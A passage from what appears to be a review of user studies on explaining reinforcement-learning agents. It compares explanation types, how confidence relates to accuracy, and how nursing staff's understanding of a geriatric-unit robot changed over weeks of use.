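Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal, and its accuracy ranged from about 69% for energy pills and ghosts to 40% for dots. The written description seemed to work for one goal, survival, where people were right 46.5% of the time. Part of that success came from a tendency to choose "survive", which people did in 144 of 400 answers although it was correct in only 100.

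The study compares single explanations with one another and had neither a combined group nor a behaviour-only group. The 25% expected from guessing can't replace a behaviour-only group, because people who see the game without an explanation may do better than chance. The best explanation was also a clip of the agent playing, which is what behaviour-only groups see in other experiments. The result may be a success for that method of explanation, or a sign that watching a well-chosen moment is more informative than the other three explanations.

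### Feeling that one understands

Towers and colleagues found that participants' confidence correlated only weakly with whether they had named the goal correctly. Participants were confident or very confident about more than half of their 1,600 answers. They got 38% of these confident answers right, compared with 31% of the answers they felt neutral or unsure about.

The gap between felt and actual understanding can also grow with experience. Over five weeks, *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot in a geriatric unit. The robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones, for example when it detected someone on the floor. The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as how it recognises a closed door, and rated how sure they were of each answer.

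The researchers separated the features that a person had been able to learn about from those that they had not. After an introductory tutorial, people felt they better understood even the features it had not covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their understanding of these features at 0.16 on average before the tutorial and 0.41 after it, but their share of correct answers rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, an increase that was not significant.

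The table shows how understanding then correlated with the number of hours people had been logged in to the robot's app.

| Features | Felt understanding | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Those people could have learned about | 0.62 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Those they could not have learned about | 0.30 | −0.40 |

People who had used the robot more felt they understood it better, but their answers weren't significantly better, even about the features they could have learned about. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that wrong ideas persisted because nothing the robot did corrected them.

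The p-values are probably too small because the analysis treated 67 questionnaires as independent, although at most 31 people filled them in. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this problem inflating the units of analysis. The staff also chose how much to use the app, so those who used it most may have been more confident to begin with. The study did not compare kinds of explanation, but it gives researchers a reason to measure accuracy again after weeks of use rather than rely on users' reports that they have got to know a system.

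*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* set out to show that almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whatever its quality, and cites a small earlier study in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. In its own study, satisfaction with the practice section, satisfaction with the agent and the perceived power of the explanations did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people given no reasons were, if anything, the most satisfied. With about 30 people per group, this does not establish that the groups were equally satisfied. However, the explanations that led to better test scores than the empty ones did not receive significantly higher ratings.

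Ratings and accuracy can agree, but experimenters have to measure both to find out whether they do. In the coffee experiment, people with explanations were more accurate, more satisfied and more trusting, and reported a lower workload.

### Other users, other agents and inaccurate explanations

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers with little or no training in AI, which suits a question about ordinary users. Their results may not apply to developers looking for a fault in an agent, who have more practice with charts of Q-values, more time and a stronger reason to study a second explanation. The eight players in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had spent an average of more than 1,000 hours on strategy games, so their results may not apply to people without that experience, or vice versa.

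An experiment with 124 people may still involve only one agent. Random assignment and a small p-value support the claim that other people would respond similarly to the same agent and decisions, but not claims about other agents. Anderson and colleagues studied one agent at 14 decisions, and the best group changed from one decision to the next, so a different selection of decisions could have favoured a different explanation. The coffee-making agents were unusual because researchers overtrained each one on a single unchanging kitchen so that small changes would make it fail.

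Small games also limit the number of possible explanations. In the tank game, the program could compute five saliency maps for each of the 24 reward bars, or 120 in all. With 100 possible actions instead of four, there would be 600 bars and 3,000 maps. Someone would have to choose which to show, and the benefit of a second explanation would depend partly on that choice. Anderson and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to a game like StarCraft II.

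How much people in the behaviour-only condition can learn depends on what the game shows them. Anderson and colleagues point out that anything on the screen that helps people work out the agent's reasoning, including the map and the score, is itself a kind of explanation. Their control group could see how many points each attack earned. People watching a self-driving car on a real road would see no score, so they would know less, and reward bars might add more.

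Most of the experiments were also short. The typical participant spent 14 minutes on the goal-identification study and 21 minutes on the coffee study, and even the laboratory sessions on the tank game lasted about two hours. After a week, a second explanation might help more because people can read it quickly, or less because they have stopped looking at it. There is little evidence on how mental models change over longer periods. Anderson and colleagues describe a six-week study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted whether managers could be interrupted. Explanations helped people drop some misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed the same.

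Finally, an explanation can be clear and still misrepresent the agent. Zhang and colleagues state that their causal graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning. In a simplified version of their strategy game, the local graphs correctly predicted 86% of the agent's actions, counting only situations where the graph identified causes for the action. A user who learned the graphs perfectly and relied on nothing else would still mispredict about one in seven of those actions.

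Reading an inaccurate explanation more carefully can make a user's mental model of the agent worse. A second explanation may expose the error if it comes from an independent source, such as a video of what the agent did. If both come from the same approximate model of the agent, they can agree and both be wrong, and the user will have more reason to feel sure.
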